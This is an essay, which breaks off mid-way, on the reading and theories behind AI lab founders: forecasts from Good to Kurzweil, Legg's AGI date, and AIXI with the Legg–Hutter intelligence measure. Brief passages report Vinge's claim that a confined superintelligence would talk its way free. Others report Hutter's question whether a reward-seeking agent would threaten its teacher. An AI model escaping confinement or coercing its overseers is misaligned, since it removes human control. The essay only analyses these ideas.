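# The books and ideas that shaped the founders of leading AI labs

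## The founders, their labs and how influence can be shown

Many founders of the leading artificial intelligence companies read about machines more intelligent than humans long before they tried to build one. Some met the idea in science fiction, others in technological forecasts, mathematical theories of intelligence, or philosophy about human extinction. Some came to it through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and expected value to decide how to do the most good. Histories of the atomic bomb gave some of them a comparison for their own work. It is fairly easy to find out what a founder read but much harder to find out how it influenced them, because a person can love a novel for decades and still start a company for unrelated reasons.

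### The labs

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have founders with ties to this body of writing. Meta's research lab and the Chinese company DeepSeek are useful comparisons.

| Lab | Founded | Founders | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | London; Google bought it in 2014 |
| Facebook AI Research (now Meta) | 2013 | Mark Zuckerberg, Yann LeCun | Comparison case |
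| OpenAI | December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others | Began as a non-profit |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and others | The Amodeis came from OpenAI |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and others | Musk's second AI lab |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Comparison case; grew out of a Chinese hedge fund |
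| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Sutskever's second lab |

OpenAI's founding statement (2015) named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. Five colleagues joined the Amodei siblings at Anthropic, according to Built In's company profile, *Anthropic*. Hetzner (2024) reported that Sutskever's partners at Safe Superintelligence were Levy, whom he knew from OpenAI, and Gross, a former AI executive at Apple.

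Some of these people have since changed jobs. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division.

Musk and Sutskever each helped found two of the five labs, and the Amodeis worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic. Any of these founders could have picked up a book's ideas from a colleague without reading it. Treating each lab as separate evidence of a book's influence would therefore probably mean counting some of the same conversations several times.

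If Zuckerberg and LeCun at Meta and Liang at DeepSeek set out to build advanced AI without this reading, then nobody needed it to want to build advanced AI. The books might still have affected who started first or how the founders organised the work.

### Some terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. Founders have not always used the term. In 2015 OpenAI's founders described the same idea as "human-level AI" and imagined systems that would match people on "virtually every intellectual task", so a search of their statement for "AGI" would miss it.

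*Superintelligence* means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The word is also used more loosely. ABC News, in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, explained it as AI systems that are smarter than humans, which would include a machine slightly cleverer than an average person. The difference matters because much of the worry about superintelligence depends on the machine being far ahead. People might well manage to correct or switch off one that was only a little ahead.

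An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived, whereas a war that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In 2015, OpenAI's founders worried about AI "built or used incorrectly", and alignment mostly concerns how AI is built. A system that faithfully helps a criminal is being misused, which is a separate problem. A *frontier system* is an AI model among the most capable of its time, so the frontier systems of 2019 would look weak in 2026 and no longer qualify.

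### What a claim of influence needs

Showing that a book influenced a founder's decision requires showing that the founder read it before making the decision, that it changed something the founder believed, and that the founder acted on the changed belief.

Stories that credit science fiction with an invention are often wrong because no work of fiction was involved. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, gives a well-known example in *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022). The novelist Arthur C. Clarke set out the idea of the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, when he was a young air force officer, but people like to say he invented it in a story. Dillon considers claims of direct influence very rare, and often apocryphal on inspection.

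Dates are easier to check and can rule out a claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, so it could have influenced the founding of OpenAI a year later but not that of DeepMind in 2010. Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, two years before he helped start DeepMind, so we know without asking him that the works he discussed in it came early enough to have influenced that decision.

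A changed belief is the hardest kind of influence to show, because it takes some record of what the founder thought beforehand. Musk calls himself a utopian anarchist of the kind that the novelist Iain M. Banks described, as the science magazine Nautilus noted, although Banks's utopia has no place for billionaires. This is decent evidence that Musk read Banks and liked him, but hardly evidence that Banks changed Musk's mind about anything, since readers often take from a novel what they already wanted and ignore the rest.

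Actions can also show influence. Dillon's other example is Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research. Clarke had written fiction about a space elevator, and Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, unsuccessfully, to design a pulley that could haul things into space. This still looks like the plainest kind of influence, because Minsky read about a machine and tried to build it. Most reading doesn't work like this. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that she thought science fiction was good for brainstorming but bad for product development, because stories reward drama over prudence. If she is right, a novel may well widen a founder's sense of what is possible but contribute very little to any particular choice.

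It is tempting to skip all this and point to resemblance. A founder's worries sound like a philosopher's, so the founder must have got them from the philosopher. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) gives a good reason not to. Several of the scholars who first asked whether machines could deserve moral consideration, among them David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, arrived at somewhat similar ideas without citing one another in their earliest writings. Bursts of technical progress seem to have set off ethical discussion again and again, among people largely unaware of the previous round. They had a common cause in the technology. (Two of the scholars may have been in touch privately, so a missing citation doesn't prove independence either.)

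The same could be true of the labs. OpenAI's founders named no book in their 2015 statement. As background, they described the recent success of deep learning, a technique in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Someone who had never read about superintelligence could have begun to worry after seeing those results.

Vocabulary is a weak clue for much the same reason. Sutskever put "superintelligence" in his company's name, but by 2024 the word was in wide use. The company's conduct is more informative. He and his partners promised to insulate their work from "short-term commercial pressures", and two years later they still had no product, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Going without revenue costs more than issuing a statement, though a substantial investment from a company like Nvidia lowers that cost.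 It suggests that Sutskever means what he says about superintelligence, but it doesn't show where he got the idea.

Even when a claim meets all four criteria, other causes, such as money, rivalry and personal history, may also have played a part. A founder who read the book, changed his mind and acted on it might have done much the same thing without reading it.

### Which evidence counts for more

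The best evidence is what founders wrote at the time in emails, theses, blog posts and forum comments. These have dates, and the founders wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. For example, someone who wrote in 2008 that machine intelligence might be dangerous did not yet have a famous company whose origins they had to explain.

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was one of the founders of AI as a field. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) built an archive from his papers at Carnegie Mellon University to trace how literature shaped his life and work. Nothing comparable exists for most of the lab founders, whose papers are largely private. Only a selection has become public, usually because someone had a reason to release it.

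Public documents can change after publication, so they should be checked against copies made at the time. On 11 December 2015, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In that copy, the founders want AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The blogger Patrick Durusau copied the same words that day in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015). On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely". This may be only a stylistic edit, but a reader who relied on the current page would wrongly conclude that the founders put no safety condition on sharing AI in that sentence.

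Writing from the time can also mislead, because people may tailor what they say to the recipient. A founder who emails a rich man known to fear AI has a reason to sound afraid of AI. The email proves that the founder knew the argument by that date, but not how strongly he believed it.

Later recollection ranks lower, and recollection by a famous founder is weaker evidence than it looks. People tend to remember the past as leading up to the present. A boy who read two hundred books, one of them about robots, will remember that one if he grows up to run an AI lab. Founders also have an audience of recruits, investors and regulators, and a book that showed them the future at fifteen makes a better story for all of them than good pay or friends in the field. The story becomes more fixed with each interview. Interviewers seldom look for people who read the same books at the same age and went into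 other work.

Recollections still have some value as evidence. They are stronger evidence when they embarrass the speaker, or when a rival with no reason to help remembers the same thing. Sometimes they are the only evidence, particularly for childhood reading.

Biographers' accounts come last. A good biographer can compare witnesses, as Mallaby (2026) did in *The Infinity Machine*, drawing on over thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on detractors and rivals. But on a question like what Hassabis read as a teenager, a biographer mostly depends on Hassabis himself, so the account is usually secondhand recollection, selected to suit a narrative. If a biographer prints an old letter, the letter counts as evidence from its own time.

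### What AI researchers say they read

Almost nobody has studied the question systematically. In *AI & SF?* (2022), McCarty, editor of the journal *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, observed that people had remarked on the link between AI and science fiction for decades but that empirical studies were lacking. His journal published one of the few, *What AI researchers read* (2022), by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard.

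Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found that literature played a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and modelling possible futures for society and technology. They offered these as an initial classification for others to test.

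Research focus and career choice come closest to the decisions founders make, but the examples of influence on them are modest. A researcher in network technology recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* influenced his team's work when it came out, making them think about a cooler interface but not supplying the research ideas. Another, who worked on affective computing (systems that deal with human emotion), said that Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of how people behave. One interviewee named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, a real-life version of Asimov's robot psychologist Susan Calvin. Of the examples Dillon describes, this one most resembles the stories founders tell about themselves, though it is also a recollection.

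Elsewhere, reading worked more like a shared language. One major British AI centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them. Dillon cautions that the shared canon may keep some people out, particularly if, as the interviews suggest, white Anglo-American men wrote most of it. Researchers also needed to know the popular stories to talk to the public, often to explain that their work was nothing like *The Terminator*. They had reason to explain this, as the comparison came up on the day OpenAI launched, when Durusau headed his post with a joke about the company not being called SkyNet, after the murderous computer in those films.

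Researchers often found help with ethics in works outside science fiction. One used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another credited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with greater self-awareness about ethics. To imagine possible futures, they turned to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, and to the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists, as a model of life after work.

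Reading influences the working lives of some AI researchers, in more ways than the popular story of an invention copied from a novel suggests. It is unclear how far this applies to founders. A sample of twenty people in one country can show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. The nearest comparable project, *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, was smaller, with fourteen interviews at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its researchers independently coded each transcript line by line for whatever had shaped people's careers. This guards against one analyst reading too much into a transcript, but it can't correct an interviewee's faulty memory.

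A larger difficulty is that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed only people who had already gone into AI, so the interviews can't show whether Asimov's readers enter the field more often than other people do. If nearly everyone in AI has read Asimov, reading him can't explain why a handful of them founded labs and the rest did not. The interviews also covered leisure reading, whereas much of what the founders point to was closer to their work, such as technical papers, forecasts and philosophy that argued outright for a conclusion about machines. Such an argument can change a belief more directly than a novel can. Nobody asked the twenty researchers about a decision like founding a lab, which involves more than the few years a researcher risks in choosing a topic. A founder has to raise money, hire people and decide that building the technology is better than leaving it alone.

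## Forecasts of machine intelligence from Good to Kurzweil

Forecasts of machine intelligence come with dates, and someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 has more reason to start work soon than someone who expects it in 2100. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both read Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose popular books predicted when machine intelligence would arrive, based on an argument much older than the books.

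### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that people should expect them to take control. Good described how this might happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this rapid rise in machine intelligence an *intelligence explosion*.

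The philosopher David Chalmers took up the argument after an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference that also comes into DeepMind's early history. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
3. If so, AI will follow that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

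Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He also makes exceptions for disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention.

Good's reasoning does not show that human-level AI will exist. Chalmers argues for that separately, on the grounds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. Good's contribution is the idea that machines would then improve themselves. This leads to an explosion only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design, a condition he does not state. Suppose a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can build a successor only 5 per cent better than itself, which can build one only 2.5 per cent better again, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but the total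 gain levels off at about a fifth.

Good's forecasts of when machine intelligence would arrive were too early. In 1962 he expected a computer that could design better computers by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, according to Becker (2025), in the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*. Three years later he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the century ended. He was more accurate about its design, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and the labs later used artificial neural networks. He thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Much of the later writing on AI risk is about whether such a machine would be that docile.

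### Vinge and Moravec

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had not followed his idea through to its disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Progress would then become so fast that people could no longer predict what came next, a point he called the *singularity*. He thought greater-than-human intelligence might come from computer networks, biology or closer links between people and computers as well as from AI, and guessed that improving human intelligence would be an easier way to reach it than pure AI.

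Vinge's argument that nobody could prevent the singularity probably matters more to the labs than the dates he predicted for it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would have years, by its own clock, to think of advice that would incidentally set it free. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, he argued, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

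Vinge still thought people could choose the initial conditions, much as a small push can set the direction of an avalanche. A reader who accepts that the singularity is coming regardless, and that early choices shape it, is close to wanting to make those choices personally. Vinge didn't draw that conclusion, and his claim of inevitability is weaker than it sounds. Competition gives people a motive to build a technology but can't make it possible, and the bans he mentions come from fiction. He also admitted that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, hardware at the time might be ten orders of magnitude short and the singularity might never happen.

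Vinge cited Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, on hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. In computer vision, a million instructions per second was enough to track a white line, and a hundred million was enough to follow a road. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the whole brain, extended past trends in hardware, and expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s.

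Chalmers disagreed, and thought the biggest bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms, which nobody had come close to doing. The next fifteen years fit Moravec's view better, because so much of the progress came from *scaling*, which means improving an AI model by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), data and computing power.

### Kurzweil's estimate

Kurzweil turned this kind of reasoning into a sum that anyone could follow. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied rough figures for the human brain:

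100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per connection per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

In 1997, about $2,000 of specialised chips could do some 2 × 10^9 of these calculations a second, which left a ten-millionfold gap. Closing it would take about 23 doublings. Kurzweil assumed one doubling a year and arrived at 2020. For an ordinary $1,000 personal computer, he estimated 2025.

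The figures for the brain are guesses, but as long as the doublings continue, even large errors in them change the forecast date relatively little. Kurzweil told critics that a thousandfold error would move his date by only nine years, and a billionfold error by twenty-six.

The weakest step comes after the multiplication, because a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Kurzweil conceded in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software was more controversial than the hardware. He planned to get the software by copying the brain, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that during the 2020s people would observe all the relevant workings of neurons from inside the brain. Becker found that non-invasive scans of living brains were not appreciably sharper in 2024 than in 2000.

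In 2026 the forecast looks partly right. The cheap computer with the speed of a brain is late. Becker puts ordinary personal computers at not much more than a trillion operations a second, 20,000 times short of Kurzweil's 1999 figure. That seems to leave out graphics cards, the chips AI researchers use, since Legg reported ten times that speed from a desktop with two good cards in 2009. Even that is 2,000 times short. The fastest supercomputers, at about 10^18 operations a second, are well past Kurzweil's figure. His other prediction, human-level AI by 2029, looks far more plausible than it did in 2005, but AI got this far without the brain scans. Neural networks learned from data instead, in data centres that cost vastly more than $1,000.

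Other forecasts of this kind have already missed. Chalmers lists Good's date of 2000 and one of 2021 from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later disowned it. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, it will be only modest evidence for Kurzweil's method, because with enough people extending similar curves, somebody was likely to predict roughly the right year.

### The trouble with exponential curves

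The main objection to these forecasts is that exponential growth stops. In 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of population growth and concluded, tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Thorstad (2024) uses the same forecast in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to show how little we can infer about a trend's future from its rapid growth so far.

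Thorstad's explanation is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research.

Kurzweil knew that every technology levels off, but he argued that another then replaces it, as vacuum tubes replaced electromechanical computers and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so the overall curve keeps rising. Becker fairly objects that nothing guarantees the replacement will arrive on time. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing with carbon nanotubes to follow silicon about now, but it hasn't appeared.

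Good's argument suggests a better reply. The chip industry had to find and pay those extra researchers, whereas a world with capable AI could copy them. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, discussed a population explosion of artificial researchers in 1985. The disagreement is then about which of two rates is larger. Suppose each doubling of machine ability takes *r* times as much research as the one before, and also multiplies the research that machines can do by *g*. The time each doubling takes then changes by a factor of *r*/*g*. If *g* is larger, the doublings speed up, and a series of two years, one year, six months and so on, for example, adds up to only four years. If *r* is larger, growth slows even though machines do all the research.

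For chips, *r* was only about 1.15, because research rose eighteenfold over roughly 21 doublings. That doesn't look like a high bar, but it comes from one technology in one period. AI research also needs electricity, factories and experiments, which copying a program doesn't provide. Thorstad wants believers to show that the growth would last until machines exceed people as much as people exceed mice, but they haven't.

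These are weak arguments against starting an AI lab, because a founder only needs human-level AI to be possible within their working life. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence.

### Legg's date

Legg is the clearest example of a founder who made a dated forecast like Kurzweil's. He read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and, more than twenty years ago, first estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, according to EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023). He stood by that estimate in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Readers can check this history against his old blog.

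At the end of 2009, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In a more exact forecast, his most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. On such a curve, the fifty-fifty point falls between the peak and the average, here at about 2027. "50 per cent by 2028" is therefore a fair summary of what Legg believed before he helped start DeepMind, but the 2028 seems to come from his 2009 calculation rather than his earlier predictions.

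He was less sure about the late dates than about the middle ones. In 2009 he had apparently put the chance of a date after 2036 at only about 5 per cent. In a 2011 questionnaire he gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050.

Legg's reasons now differed somewhat from Kurzweil's. He had always been a bit sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that computing power grows even faster than exponentially, though he now saw some evidence for it. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He was optimistic about this because of the neuroscience he was learning at University College London. The brain looked to him like a sensible design for an AGI, and researchers already partly understood its system for learning from reward. They understood the cortex much less well, but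 he guessed that artificial networks would be able to fill its role within about ten years.

He didn't adopt Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion either. In 2011 he thought a human team would probably scale up the first human-level machine. He thought the machine's self-improvement after that could be very fast, or could be impossible.

Carl Shulman, one of the readers who questioned Legg's 2009 post, asked how he could be so confident when other well-informed people disagreed, among them Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right, but that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that this might reflect whom he had asked.

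### Starting a company on a forecast

DeepMind began the next year, when most researchers thought its goal was remote. Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers because they feared looking like cranks. Chalmers took the singularity more seriously than most academics, but even he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In a later survey of leading AI researchers, which Thorstad cites, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

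A forty-year wait for a solution is harder for a company than for a professor, because the company has to keep finding investors in the meantime. Legg's forecast put machine intelligence fifteen to eighteen years away, which is a long wait for venture capital but not an impossible one. In a conversation at Stanford introduced by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that people were "quite confused" by the early pitch to investors, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

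Legg's posts show that he held the belief before the company existed, which is stronger evidence than we have for the influence of most founders' reading. They don't show what he would have done if he had expected AGI in 2050. The forecast probably mattered less to Hassabis. He told the Stanford audience that he had always planned to spend his life on AI, and would have found a way to do it in academia or elsewhere if the company had failed. He also said that by 2010 he and his colleagues felt ready to make fast progress. A forecast could still help explain why he started then and why he chose a company. Later, DeepMind's program went months without winning a single point at the video game Pong, and as the money ran down Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early.

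Dario Amodei's reading took much longer to have any visible effect. His sister Daniela told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that he first became interested in AI at college after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. The dates just about fit, since the book came out in 2005 and he graduated in 2006. He then studied the retinas of salamanders for a doctorate in biophysics. By his own account, he was impressed by the success of neural networks at computer vision around 2012, and he moved into AI two years later, when the Chinese company Baidu hired him. If Kurzweil had fully convinced him that machines would match people by 2029, he might have moved sooner. The book may have left him readier to notice the results in computer vision, though the evidence for this is his sister's memory some twenty years later. By the time he left OpenAI to start Anthropic, he could draw on years of results from his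 own field.

### What the founders say now

Lab leaders now use Kurzweil's vocabulary. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman called Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* "essential reading". Hassabis said at Stanford in June 2026 that people would look back in ten years and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He thinks AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

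Sam Altman went further in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that the takeoff had already started. His singularity is very different from Vinge's. Altman expects people to get used to each advance as it comes, so that a curve of progress that looks vertical from a distance feels smooth to those living through it. He describes AI that helps researchers build better AI as an early form of self-improvement. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought prediction would fail, but Altman predicted that systems able to work out novel insights would arrive in 2026 and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

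Amodei is more critical of the idea. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he rejects the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He argues that cells and animals grow at their own speed, which limits how fast experiments on them can run. Sometimes the data needed to answer a question don't exist, and more intelligence can't replace them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far more intelligent mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits slow people down, and no intelligence can break the laws of physics. Amodei thinks intelligent machines would find ways past some of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments.

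Amodei expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, enough to cure most cancers and eventually double the human lifespan. Good and Vinge wrote little about the delays involved in laboratory work. Amodei had worked in a laboratory, and according to Bloomberg Businessweek, its slow pace frustrated him.

These limits apply less to research on AI itself, because many of the experiments run on computers. In a 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei wrote that AI would account for most AI progress, although people would remain central for a while. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

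## Two theories of intelligence: universal agents and scaled neural networks

Legg thought in 2009 that the main problem left was finding the right algorithms, and the founders of the labs took different approaches to finding them. Legg brought to DeepMind a mathematical theory of a perfectly intelligent agent, which earns as much reward as possible in any environment. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei worked from a simpler belief, that neural networks get better when researchers make them larger and train them on more data. Legg learned his theory from papers and his doctoral supervisor, while Sutskever and Amodei got much of their belief from their own experiments, so less of it came from reading.

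### Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, who later wrote about a population explosion of artificial researchers, asked how an ideal reasoner would predict the next item in a sequence. This is difficult because many explanations fit any given data. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of an intelligence test that shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 for k = 5.

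The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that someone who strictly followed this advice alone could learn nothing from a watch, because any time would remain equally possible whatever the watch showed. Solomonoff kept every explanation but gave simpler ones more weight. In his scheme, an explanation is a computer program that would print the data seen so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If only two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 13, the shorter one gets eight times the weight, so its prediction has a probability of 8/9. As more data arrive, programs that predicted wrongly are dropped.

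This method, *Solomonoff induction*, learns very quickly to predict any sequence that follows a pattern a computer could describe. But no computer can carry it out exactly, because that would mean checking infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running.

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. An astronomer who predicts the path of a planet doesn't change it, whereas a chess player changes the game with every move. Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate in Switzerland, extended the method in the late 1990s to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. The agent receives an observation and a numerical reward after each action. It then chooses its next action as follows:

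1. It finds every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far.
2. It weights each program by its length, as Solomonoff did.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the total reward each program would deliver, and averages these totals using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world and needs no instructions beyond the reward. It is impossible to build, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Researchers built much weaker approximations. One approximation learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

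### The Legg–Hutter measure

If AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, the same mathematics should give a score to every other agent. Legg and Hutter began by collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and summed them up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

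- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a game, including the rule for handing out rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
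- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
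| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | about 0.59 |

The generalist scores higher overall, although it does only half as well as the specialist in the most heavily weighted environment. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it gets little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

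The ranking depends on the programming language, however, because a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose environments B and C took 4 and 5 bits to describe in a different language. Their weights would fall to 1/16 and 1/32, the generalist would score about 0.33, and the specialist would win. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem and expected it to matter little for highly capable agents if the language is simple, but they had no elegant solution. The preference for simplicity is also open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many settings but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. If the problems people care about are messy, an agent could earn a high score mostly from problems that nobody cares about.

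Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing requirements out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat able to reason like a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The omission is reasonable in a definition, but an engineer most needs to know how much intelligence a given amount of computing will produce.

### Legg's thesis and the danger

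In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) wanted to show that scientists could study machines far more intelligent than people. He thought the brain was probably far from the limit of intelligence, because the wires on a microchip were already 20 times thinner than the brain's nerve fibres and carried signals 4 million times faster.

He discussed three ways of getting there: scaling down AIXI, simulating the brain, and evolving intelligent programs. His own results were discouraging about the first, because they ruled out a short, all-purpose version of AIXI. He had proved that a program able to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be complex, and that beyond a certain point mathematicians could not prove that such a program works.

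Legg found the brain more promising. The neocortex, which handles vision, hearing, language and planning, has much the same layered structure throughout. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process them. Legg took this as a sign that the neocortex might learn most of its abilities by the same method. He moved into neuroscience after his thesis, which fits this argument.

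Legg ends the thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He quotes Good on the intelligence explosion and argues that people dominate the earth because of their intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than people would have enormous power. It could bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Legg wants people to prepare early because ethics develops more slowly than technology. Societies argued for centuries over racial and sexual equality, so he thinks good answers about superintelligence are unlikely to come quickly. If people wait until the machines seem close, he argues, they will have no time to think about these questions.

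Legg doesn't conclude that nobody should build the machines, and he says little about how a disaster would happen. He writes that "power amplifies intention", which fits a person using a powerful machine better than a machine with its own goal. Hutter was more specific four years later. He imagined putting AIXI in a robot and letting it loose in society, and listed questions that researchers should study first. These included whether it would threaten its teacher to get more reward, and whether agents that care only about reward would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers". He hoped mathematicians could eventually prove the answers, but most of the questions were unexplored.

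The thesis shows that Legg already took the danger seriously in 2008, but it is weak evidence about why he started a company. Someone who believes that superintelligence could be disastrous, and that people should prepare, might research safety, lobby governments or try to build it first, and the mathematics in the thesis gives no reason to prefer building it.

### From the measure to Atari

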